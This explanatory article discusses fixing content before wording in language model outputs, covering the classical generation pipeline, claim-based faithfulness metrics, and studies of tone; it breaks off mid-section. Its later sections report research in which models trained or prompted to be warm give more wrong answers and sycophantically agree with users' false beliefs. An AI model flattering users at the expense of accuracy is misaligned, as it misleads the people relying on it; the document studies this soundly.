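# Separating what to say from how to say it in language model outputs

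## What does it mean to separate content from wording?

Writing an informative text involves deciding what to say and how to say it. The content of the text is the set of claims it makes, with their conditions, quantities and degree of confidence. Its register is the choice of vocabulary, tone, formality and complexity that suits a setting or reader. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally decides both in a single pass, without first settling which claims to make. If a user adds "keep it simple" or "be encouraging" to a question, the instruction can therefore change the claims in the answer, even if the user only meant to change the tone.

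One-pass generation produces content and wording together in a single response. The alternative is to fix the content in one step and word it in a later one. "Commit-then-render" is a descriptive label for this family of designs, not an established name. The committed content is whatever the first step passes to the second, such as a plan, a list of claims, a neutral draft or a solved answer. The renderer is the model, program or template that turns it into the final text. The simplest design to try is probably two-pass generation, where a model answers first and a second call rewrites the answer in the required style or format.

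### One trial, two readers

An invented drug trial makes the distinction concrete. Its report comes down to five claims:

1. The trial followed 20,000 adults over 65, half of whom received the drug.
2. The yearly rate of stroke was 4% without the drug and 3% with it.
3. The yearly rate of serious bleeding was 1% without the drug and 2% with it.
4. The trial excluded people with kidney disease.
5. It ended after one year.

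A version for a doctor might read:

> The trial followed 20,000 adults aged over 65 for one year and treated half of them. It excluded people with kidney disease. Over the year, 3% of the treated group had a stroke, compared with 4% of the untreated group, and 2% of the treated group had serious bleeding, compared with 1% of the untreated group.

And for a patient:

> The study looked at 20,000 people over 65, half of whom took the drug. About 3 in 100 people who took it had a stroke during the year, compared with about 4 in 100 who didn't. Serious bleeding went up from about 1 in 100 people to about 2 in 100. The study stopped after one year and included nobody with kidney disease.

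The two versions share few phrases, but both make all five claims. A third version, also for the patient, might read: "Good news! This drug lowers your risk of stroke by a quarter, though some people bleed a little more easily." The register is suitable and the arithmetic is correct, since 3 is a quarter less than 4. But this version describes a doubling of serious bleeding as bleeding "a little more easily", and it omits the sentence most important to a reader with kidney disease. Rewording can also add claims. A version for doctors that called the trial "randomised" would look normal, but none of the five lines makes that claim.

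Faithfulness is agreement between a text and the content or source it should convey. To check it, evaluators usually break texts into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be judged supported or unsupported as a whole. A strict checker would split the first line of the list further. Claim recall is the share of committed claims that the final text keeps, and claim precision is the share of the final text's claims that the committed content supports. The cheerful version scores lower on recall and the "randomised" version on precision.

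### The classical pipeline

The split between what to say and how to say it is much older than language models. It comes from natural language generation, the field that builds programs to turn data or other information into text. Kempen (1992) dates the oldest generators to the early 1970s. They turned a shallow representation of one isolated sentence's meaning into that sentence, but didn't address where the meaning came from. Goldman (1975) complained in *The Boundaries of Language Generation* that the vast majority of research in his day dealt with the "tail end" of the process. Thompson (1977) sketched a computer model of language production in *Strategy and tactics*, and the field adopted the two terms in the title. Dale, Scott and Di Eugenio (1998) recount in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Natural Language Generation* that "strategy" came to refer to what to say and "tactics"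 to how to say it.

McKeown (1982), in *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation*, described a program that focused on strategy. TEXT answered questions about the structure of a US naval research database of vehicles and weapons. For "What is a ship?" it first selected the relevant part of the database. It then chose a schema, a standard pattern for that kind of answer. The schema for a definition starts with the class the thing belongs to, then gives its attributes and an example. TEXT filled the schema with propositions from the database, and when several fit, it picked the one most closely connected to what came just before. McKeown called the finished set of propositions the message. A separate "tactical component" used a grammar to translate the message into English. For example, one proposition identified the entities OCEAN-ESCORT and CRUISER as ships whose mode of travel is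 the surface, and the component translated it as "The ocean escort and the cruiser are surface ships." The message is a very pure form of committed content, because it is complete before any English exists and anyone who can read the notation can inspect it.

By the 1990s this arrangement was close to standard. In *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, Reiter (1994) compared five systems based on very different linguistic theories and found much the same modules in each: one to determine content, one to plan sentences and one to generate the surface text, often with small extra modules for word forms and formatting. The modules formed a one-way pipeline, in which each received information only from the previous module and from shared knowledge bases. Reiter explained the agreement by engineering convenience, since a one-way pipeline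 has fewer interfaces to build and debug. With five modules, for example, it has 4 interfaces, compared with 8 if information flows both ways and 20 if every module connects to every other.

Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, give the usual, more detailed list of six tasks: choosing the information, ordering it, grouping it into sentences, finding words, deciding how to refer to things, and producing well-formed sentences. For the drug trial, the first two tasks produce the five numbered lines. The doctor's text and the patient's text differ in the other four tasks.

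Critics objected early on that content and wording cannot be separated so cleanly. The best-known examples are Danlos's, which Blumenstyk and McKeown discussed in the 1980s in *Monitoring Conceptual and Linguistic Decisions to Generate Coherent Text*. "John shot Mary. He killed her" works in either order, but "John assassinated the Pope. He shot him" works in only one. So the order of the facts, which is supposed to be settled before the wording, depends on the choice of verb. Danlos concluded that no general rule could govern such cases. Blumenstyk and McKeown thought one could. "Kill" conveys only that someone caused a death, while "assassinate" adds intention and a famous victim, and they argued that the sentence with the more specific verb becomes the main point and has to come first. Their program checked its choice of verbs against its planned order and withdrew one of the two decisions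 when they conflicted.

The example involves more than word order, because a single word in it adds claims of its own. Much the same thing happens when a renderer writes "the drug prevents strokes" for committed content in which a rate goes from 4% to 3%.

Length limits cause a similar problem. A limit of 30 words is easy to state for the finished text, but Gatt and Krahmer point out that the early modules work before there are any words to count. If the five trial claims do not fit, the renderer has to choose what to cut, although it has less information than any other component about what matters.

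Neural networks then merged the separate stages of text generation. The end-to-end systems in *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019) convert data into text without explicit intermediate representations, and large language models extend that approach to almost any request. *RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline* (Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft, 2026) describes the old tasks as implicit. The network still selects content, orders it and puts it into words, but it distributes those decisions across learned representations, where nobody can check them one at a time. According to *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025), neural systems tend to be fluent but not always factually correct, while the reverse is true of rule-based systems.

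### Two factorisations

A little notation makes the difference between the designs exact. Let x be the question together with any source material, a the audience or requested style, and y the final text. One-pass generation draws the text directly:

y ~ p(y | x, a)

Commit-then-render draws the committed content c first and the text second:

c ~ p(c | x), then y ~ p(y | c, a)

To see what the second scheme assumes, put an intermediate c into the first one too. The rules of probability allow this for any c whatever:

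p(y | x, a) = Σ_c p(c | x, a) · p(y | c, x, a)

The commit-then-render version is the same sum with two symbols struck out:

p(y | x, a) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | c, a)

Dropping a from the first factor assumes that the content does not depend on the audience, and dropping x from the second assumes that the question affects the text only through c.

Under the first assumption, the doctor and the patient get content drawn from the same distribution, but not necessarily the same content. Language models sample their output, so two draws from p(c | x) can differ even when the audience has no effect. To give both readers matching facts, a system has to draw c once and render it twice. The second assumption makes c a bottleneck, so anything the text gets right about this particular trial must have come through c, unless the renderer guessed it or learned it in training. A person who reads c has therefore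 seen all the information about the question that the renderer was given. Neither assumption guarantees that the text is faithful to c. In most current designs, p(y | c, a) is itself a language model, and it can omit the kidney exclusion even when c includes it.

One-pass generation makes neither assumption, and there is some evidence that the first would be false of it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial restrictions to ordinary questions, such as banning commas or the word "the". A careful writer could make the same points without commas, but seven models trained to follow instructions gave answers rated 14–48% lower for comprehensiveness. In a closer check on three of them, the restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Some of that gap must be ordinary variation, since two unrestricted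 answers to the same question would not share every claim. For five models, a simple regression on the internal activations predicted the answer's length before the first word appeared, with R² between 0.51 and 0.94. Length is a crude measure of content, and the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Still, it looks as if the restriction had already shaped something like a plan by the time the model began to write, which in the notation above means that c depends on a.

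### Where real systems break the assumptions

System builders often break the first assumption on purpose. Gatt and Krahmer note that the choice of information may depend on whether the readers are experts or novices. Their running example is a family of systems that summarise data from babies in intensive care, with technical detail and explanation that vary depending on whether the reader is a doctor, a nurse or a parent. The first step then becomes p(c | x, a), and the whole approach faces a serious objection, which is that no single set of claims may suit every reader.

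The assumption can also fail by accident, because requests for a style are rarely about style alone. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) defines its styles with written prompts. The prompt for an optimistic style includes the instruction to "highlight opportunities rather than obstacles", and the one for a concise style sets a maximum of 50 words. In the drug trial example, following the first prompt would mean playing down the bleeding. Even if the content step ignored the audience entirely, the audience setting would still affect the content through the renderer.

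The second assumption fails whenever the renderer can see the question. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model to solve mathematics problems and another, the translator, to restate each solution in a form that a weaker model can check. Formally, the translator takes both the problem and the solution as input, although the paper's notation omits the problem for simplicity. The translator could therefore solve the problem again and depart from the solver's solution. A chatbot rewriting its last answer could do the same, because the question is still in the conversation.

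Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents and a model writes from them, also separates content from wording only partly. Sivaprasad and colleagues see it as a partial return to the old pipeline, with retrieval selecting the content. But unlike the classical grammar modules, the model that writes the text has its own knowledge from training, which can contradict the retrieved text. It also has no built-in mechanism for rejecting inconsistent retrieved content. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the architecture does not guarantee faithfulness, so evaluation has to enforce it. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, but the point about architecture holds for any renderer that is itself a large language model.

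Hiding the question from the renderer also has a drawback, because the same five claims could answer both "What did the trial find?" and "Should my mother take this?" but need a different opening sentence for each.

### What gets committed, and what renders it

Designs differ most in how much the first step pins down.

| Committed content | For the drug trial | Usual renderer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
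| Plan | "Benefit, then harm, then limits" | The model that made the plan | The claims and figures themselves |
| Claim list | The five numbered lines | Template, grammar or language model | Emphasis, grouping and connecting words |
| Draft | A neutral paragraph | The same model in a second call | In principle only style, in practice anything |
| Solved answer | "Per 100 people a year: one stroke fewer, one serious bleed more" | A second model trained to explain | The reasoning and the caveats |
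| Internal representation | A vector of numbers | The rest of the network | Hard to say, since nobody can read the vector |

In real systems, the rows overlap. The message in TEXT was an ordered claim list, so it was also a plan. Some research tasks provide the claim list. WebNLG, a shared challenge that van Miltenburg and Lin describe, supplies sets of short structured facts, and the system only has to put them into words.

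The comma experiment included the draft design. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let three small models answer freely and then rewrite their answers under the ban. The rewrites kept 59–96% of the original length, compared with 13–52% when the models answered under the ban in a single pass. The second prompt also told the models to stay comprehensive, which probably helped.

Internal representations are the hardest to assess. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) trains a network to split a text into a content vector and a style vector. On simple controlled reviews of food and drink, a classifier given the content vector identified the content 100% of the time and the style 53% of the time. Given the style vector, it identified the style 100% of the time and the content 52% of the time. This separation is nearly complete, but the texts were built to make it possible. Activation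 steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it generates, separates the two less cleanly. It adjusts the register while the model is still composing, with no step that produces finished content first.

The renderer is a separate choice. A template cannot introduce invented facts, but it can convey only the information somebody left a gap for. Gatt and Krahmer describe a case where this sufficed: in March 2014, a program at the *Los Angeles Times* filled a prepared text with the time, place and strength of an earthquake, and the paper had the story within three minutes. A language model can also turn the drug trial into a kind letter to a worried patient, which a template could not do, but it carries every risk described above.

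*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) separates content from form without fixing the content first. The language model works only on the task, while a separate module estimates at each step how likely the output is to end up in the required format and adjusts the probabilities of the next word accordingly. Because content and form are produced together, there is no intermediate content representation c to inspect.

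### Faithful is not the same as true

All of these designs protect the step from c to y, but they don't make c correct. Kim and Lee's results are unusually clear because faithfulness and correctness are both easy to score in mathematics. Their solver, a small 2023 model trained on school-level problems, answered 57.0% of 1,024 test questions correctly. Their translator was right on only 56.9%, even though it kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time and so was almost perfectly faithful by their measure, which is based only on the final answer.

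Suppose the first step had misread the trial and recorded serious bleeding as falling from 2% to 1%. The doctor's version and the patient's version would both be faithful to c but dangerously wrong. They would also agree with each other, whereas two independent one-pass answers might have disagreed about the bleeding and given someone a reason to look again. A milder problem occurs when a renderer adds something true that the five claims don't support, such as that the risk of stroke rises with age. Checking that sentence against c would reveal the error, but checking whether it is true would not.

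Kim and Lee use a third model to catch errors. In the ideal outcome of their training game, the translator passes on the solver's answer whether or not it is right, and the third model accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

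## How can one measure whether content survives a change of wording?

Kim and Lee could measure faithfulness by comparing two final answers to a mathematics problem. A paragraph about a drug trial has no final answer, so measuring faithfulness there requires a definition of what counts as the same content in different words. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard scores of the 2000s, counted the words and phrases two texts share, so they penalise a renderer for changing the wording, which is what it is meant to do. The newer measures work by comparing claims, testing entailment, asking questions, comparing embeddings or using a judge.

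### Comparing claims

In claim-based checking, a language model splits the rewritten text into atomic claims. A second model or a person compares each claim with the committed content and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported. The model or person then looks for each committed claim in the rewritten text. The first comparison measures claim precision, and the second measures claim recall.

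Suppose a version of the drug trial written for patients keeps four of the five claims and adds that the drug "works best if you start early". Recall is 4/5. The committed content supports four of the text's five claims, so precision is also 4/5. Both scores would be the same whether the lost claim was the length of the trial or the doubling of serious bleeding.

Splitting text into claims looks fairly reliable in itself. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 automatically split claims by hand. Only one misstated the original text, though another 13 made no sense without their context. The bigger danger is leaving claims too large. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the checker tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported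 only some of them. For example, it could accept "The drug cuts strokes and is safe with kidney disease" based only on evidence that the drug cuts strokes.

Claim checking can catch changes to negations, numbers, conditions and hedges, but only if these are kept when the text is split into claims. A prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) therefore requires every number, qualifier and modifier to appear in some atomic fact. This helps, but a condition can still end up in a different fact from the one it limits. How finely the text is split also changes the verdicts, and according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the effect differs between checkers. It is therefore not safe to compare scores from studies that split their texts differently.

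### Testing entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The renderer added nothing if the committed content entails the rewrite, and lost nothing if the rewrite entails the committed content. Models trained to recognise entailment assign a probability to each direction, so they can in principle measure both additions and losses without splitting either text into parts.

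Averaging the entailment scores for the two directions hides which direction failed. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gives the publication date of his book. The average score was only 0.291, because the extra detail blocks entailment in one direction. This sensitivity to extra detail is a fault when testing whether two answers agree, but it is useful for checking a renderer, because the date is an added claim.

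Entailment models can misjudge negation, even though they learn to detect contradiction. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six automatic metrics, several of them based on entailment, on summaries that GPT-4o had rewritten in seven ways meant to preserve the facts. These included simplification and logically equivalent negation, such as "not unsafe" for "safe". All six metrics' scores changed to some degree, and even MiniCheck, one of the most stable, handled the negations poorly. No person confirmed that every rewrite kept its meaning, so some of the lower scores may have been correct. But a metric that penalizes simple sentences would score the patient's version below the doctor's even when both make the same claims.

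Entailment models also handle hedges poorly. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that they often treated accusations as facts and expected events as if they had already happened. Such a model might well miss the difference if a renderer changed "may lower the risk" to "lowers the risk".

### Asking questions of both texts

A question-based measure takes a phrase from the rewritten text and generates a question that the phrase answers. For the phrase "2 in 100", the question might be "How many people on the drug had serious bleeding?" The measure then answers the question from the committed content and compares the two answers. Questions drawn from the rewrite can expose changed and added claims, but finding omissions requires questions drawn from the committed content.

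This method suits numbers and names because they make natural answers. Words like "may" and phrases like "except in people with kidney disease" rarely do, so detailed questions about dates and doses can leave hedges and conditions untested. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), which uses the method on plain-language medical summaries, reports that some questions were too vague to answer ("What can occur over several days?") and that some sentences produced no questions.

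Their work also exposes a problem for every measure of precision. In 200 summaries written by people, 44% of the sentences explained something rather than simplifying the original, and about two thirds of those explanations could not be checked against the scientific abstract. A patient version would therefore lose precision for explaining what a stroke is. You and Guo's system looks such sentences up in medical reference works, which raised its AUC on explanations from 0.73 to 0.81. AUC is the chance that a measure scores a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one, and guessing would give 0.5. A fair score should count accurate background separately from unsupported claims about the trial.

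### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. It is popular and takes little compute, but it is the worst of these measures at detecting the errors that matter most here.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The system caught none of 56 changes of meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96, while the system raised an alarm only for scores below 0.60. This happens because reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while a faithful rewrite can replace nearly every word. The measure did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed. In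 those cases, the altered instruction scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did at least 84% of the time.

Frias's test sets are small and come from one project, and the best embedding models did much better when the faithful and unfaithful rewrites had equal word overlap with the original. But other work also finds that embeddings can miss changes in meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence left its similarity to the original at 0.98. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 widely used models generally struggled with numerical details, such as the difference between growth of 2% and 20%. Extra training can help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large gains on negation tests from training on examples of negation and hedging. For now, embeddings seem better suited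 to finding the passage a claim should be checked against than to checking the claim.

### How far to trust people and model judges

People can notice any of these errors, but they often miss them when they give one verdict on a whole text. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared human labels on four sets of summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. In theory, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but on two of the sets the human labels clearly followed the average sentence more closely than the worst one. The evidence on the other two was mixed. In the worst set, all five models objected to at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of those sentences and confirmed 22 errors. So people could easily approve a patient version with one wrong bleeding figure among several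 good sentences. Asking them about each claim separately should help them catch such errors.

Measured agreement between annotators can depend heavily on the statistic used. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged 81.8% of rewritten claims consistent with the originals. Their agreement was 0.25 on one standard statistic and 0.71 on another, mainly because the first heavily discounts agreement when most labels are the same.

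How good automatic measures look depends on the test. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, compared them with human ratings of content preservation, first on ordinary outputs of rewriting systems and then on 500 rewrites of their own. These included, for each original sentence, a faithful rewrite with a big change of style and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a content error. The figures are correlations with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

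| Measure | Ordinary outputs | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared phrases) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity word by word) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval (questions) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On ordinary outputs, similarity scores probably do well because bad rewrites also tend to look different from the original. When Pauli and colleagues removed that correlation, the scores were almost useless, and only the model judge still performed well.

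I would not read 0.82 as the accuracy of model judges in general, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

In You and Guo's results, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.99 on summaries it had corrupted itself, but 0.76 on summaries by seven language models. The second set had only 33 unfaithful examples, and its labels were incomplete. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 as a judge of rewrites that changed sentiment or removed toxic language in English, Hindi and Bengali. Its correlations with human ratings of content were between 0.39 and 0.51. Both judges are old as of late 2026, and newer ones are probably better.

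A more awkward problem is that a judge's errors may depend on the reading level. In *DETECT* (2025), the three model judges scored German simplifications for simplicity and for preserved meaning. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.25 for people. The model judges also agreed with each other about meaning less than people did (0.60 against 0.78). In *German4All* (2025), a model judge seemed stricter than people about information lost at the easier levels. Either the correlation or the strictness could make a judge give the doctor's and the patient's versions different scores for meaning, even if both preserved it equally well.

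### Which claims have to survive

One answer to the 0.8 problem is to weight the claims. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a model rate each reference fact for its relevance to the question and its centrality to the topic, and combine the ratings into a weight w. Weighted recall is then:

weighted recall = (sum of w over the claims kept) / (sum of w over all claims)

If the stroke, bleeding and kidney claims each have a weight of 1, the trial's length 0.5 and its size 0.25, the total is 3.75. Omitting the trial's size then gives a recall of 0.93, while omitting the bleeding claim gives 0.73. Weighting helps, but 0.73 still looks like a tolerable score for a text that omits the main harm.

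In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) score vital claims separately. They had GPT-4o delete the most important information from answers to questions with a single correct answer. Ordinary precision stayed at about 83%, as expected, because it measures only the claims that remain. Recall of vital claims fell from 52% to 27%. A stricter test, which flags any answer that misses a vital claim, worked less well because it flagged 68% of the damaged answers but also 54% of the intact ones, so the list of vital claims has to be short and well chosen. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from.

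The right list also depends on the reader. A patient deciding whether to take the drug can probably do without the number of participants, and a text crowded with figures may make the bleeding risk harder to notice. Plain recall would count leaving out the number as an error, even though it improves the text for that patient. A required-claims list avoids this by specifying, before generation, which claims each audience must receive. For the drug trial, both readers might need the stroke, bleeding and kidney claims, and the doctor might also need the other two. A patient version without the trial's size would score 3/3, and one without the bleeding claim would score 2/3. A text can omit optional claims without penalty, but any it includes must be correct.

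*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) offers a precedent from the evaluation of question answering. It automates a 2003 method in which assessors list the facts a good answer could contain and mark each as "vital" or "okay". Measuring whether content survives rewording would add a separate list for each audience. People still have to write these lists, and experts will disagree about some entries, so several people should draft each list independently.

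### A fair comparison

An experiment could use these measures to test whether deciding the content before the wording keeps answers faithful for different readers. One model would answer the same questions, from the same source material, for several audiences. In the direct arm, the model would write each version in one pass. In the commit-then-render arm, it would decide the content once, without knowing the audience, and then word it for each reader.

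For two readers, the second arm needs three model calls and the direct arm needs two. The experimenter should give both arms the same total computing budget, including any hidden reasoning. Otherwise, a better result from the second arm might only show that more computation helps. The direct arm could use the extra computation to reason longer or to revise its drafts with the audience in view.

Both arms also need to be scored against the same standard. The direct arm has no committed content, so the main scores have to come from comparing the texts with the source and the required-claims lists. Comparing the second arm's texts with its committed content still helps locate errors, since it shows whether an error came from misreading the trial or from wording the content inaccurately.

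To compare audiences, a checker counts the claims required for both readers that appear in both texts of each pair, and separately counts contradictions. Because models sample their output, some differences would arise even with the same audience, so the experiment should also produce two patient versions of each answer. If two direct patient versions share 90% of the required claims, and a patient and a doctor version share 70%, the audience accounts for about 20 points. A third arm could fix the content anew for each version, which would show whether any benefit comes from separating content from wording or only from giving both readers the same sampled content.

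Finally, the checker needs testing at each reading level. Frias's design is a good template because it crosses kept and changed meaning with close and distant wording, so the number of changed words alone can't make a measure succeed or fail. When Frias instead compared reversals of meaning in close wording with restatements in distant wording, the embedding models had an AUC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases. On the balanced set, their AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. People should also check a sample of the verdicts claim by claim, without knowing which arm produced the text. They should always use the same format, since judging texts singly and side by side can give different results.

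## Does asking for a tone or persona change what a model says?

If a model could adopt any tone without changing its claims, there would be little point in deciding the content before the wording. The comma experiment suggested that a trivial restriction can remove claims from an answer, but it did not test whether the answers became wrong. Researchers have tested correctness more directly for tone, personas and information about the user, mostly with questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on who asks.

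### Training a model to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. They told it to make each reply warmer but keep the exact meaning, content and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five finished models, training them further on the rewritten replies. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen (32 billion parameters) and two sizes of Llama (8 billion and 70 billion).

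Each model answered questions from four sets in its own words, before and after the warmth training. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA common misconceptions, MedQA medicine, and Disinfo conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions in a set wrong. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that accounted for differences between models and question sets.

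For plain questions, 7.43 points is a better summary than the range of 10 to 30 points that Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract. No question set reaches 10 points on average, so the range presumably describes the combinations of model, questions and added context where the damage was worst. The average gap between the warm and original models reaches 10 points only when the user adds something personal to the question. It was 11.9 points when the user added a sentence expressing sadness, and 11 points when the user added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The second result measures sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

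Some of the errors were subtler than blunt falsehoods. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), which has the same title, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. A warm model might begin its answer, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

Several controls support the link with warmth. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in error rate to 6.99 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Nor had the warm training made the models worse at everything, since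 they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The most interesting detail for commit-then-render designs is that the training data came from two-pass generation, in which GPT-4o restyled existing replies. The models trained on these rewrites then had to answer new questions in one pass, with no finished reply to stay close to, and their claims changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing often goes together with softening hard truths and avoiding disagreement, so a model that learns more of one may pick up more of the other. The rewrites may also have lost some content. The researchers compared a sample of 50 with the originals, so they could have missed a small but consistent loss, such as weaker corrections.

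### Was it the warmth or the training?

Fine-tuning on almost any new data can make a model worse at tasks the data do not resemble, an effect known as distribution shift. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that this explains much of the damage in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on it. One version of the data had warm replies, and another had the original replies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three question sets that both studies used.

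| Model | Questions | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
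| DeepSeek-R1 8B | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.8% with the warm replies and to 59.3% with the original ones. The loss of about six points also occurs without warmth, so comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute it to warmth.

The two studies are less contradictory than their titles suggest, because they used different controls. The cold models show that training on these conversations was not enough to cause the damage in the *Nature* study. But they leave open how much of the gap between warm and cold models comes from warmth doing harm and how much from coldness helping, since a habit of brief, direct answers might offset some general damage. Shi and colleagues answered that question by training on unchanged replies, but only for much heavier training. They put about five times as many conversations through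 each model, at twice the learning rate the *Nature* study used for its open models, so one would expect more general damage to begin with.

The tests also differ. Ibrahim and colleagues marked free-text answers, while Shi and colleagues mostly had the models choose from listed options or match a reference answer exactly. A model has little opportunity to be evasive when it only has to pick an option. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test asks for opinions on philosophy, politics and research after the user has expressed a view. It could hardly have detected a decline, because the untrained models already sided with the user 94–96% of the time.

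A comparison with the untrained model can therefore badly overstate the effect of tone, at least in small models. Warmth may still do harm when a sad user has a false belief and the model answers in free text. A second experiment by Shi and colleagues also suggests that warmth can do harm. They trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test tasks, in which GPT-4o answered the same questions either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to each task. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, those trained on uniformly warm answers scored 27%, 22% and 55%, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for those trained on the mixed tones. Because GPT-4o wrote the answers from scratch in each tone, their content may have differed too. In the larger experiment, however, models trained on warm replies scored slightly or clearly higher on the same test than those trained on unchanged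 replies.

### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so damage from fine-tuning cannot explain its effects. It is also what most users and developers would try first. For three of the models, Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after training, but they reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when users expressed false beliefs.

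Shi and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4o-mini and Llama 8B and compared them with a prompt that asked for direct, accurate answers. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Some of that drop may come from phrasing, since the test required an exact match. Phrasing is less likely to explain Llama's losses on multiple-choice questions, where its score fell from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA. Yet the same instructions raised Llama's score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%. Shi and colleagues think the instructions, which were long and detailed, happened to help it organise its reasoning. If so, the tone of a prompt is hard to separate from its length and detail, and some of the losses might have little to do with warmth.

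Telling a model when to be warm seems to help. One prompt asked for warmth only on emotional topics and for clear, concise answers to factual questions. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.6% on TriviaQA and Llama scored 79.5% on TruthfulQA, both slightly better than with the plain prompt. But it also made GPT-4o-mini less empathetic than usual, even in replies to people seeking counselling. Both models are old by late 2026.

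### Asking for accuracy

Newer models have a related problem when instructed to be accurate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing for a preferred answer over five messages. In one example, a team lead frustrated about a missed deadline suspects that a colleague missed it on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but doesn't present the suspicion as a fact.

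The two halves of that reply correspond to two separate scores. One measures sycophancy, which here includes unearned praise and one-sided use of evidence as well as giving in to pressure. The other measures "calibrated validation", which means accurately acknowledging what the user has shared and leaving personal decisions to them. A language model assigned the scores, which agreed with human labels at least as closely as people's labels agreed with each other.

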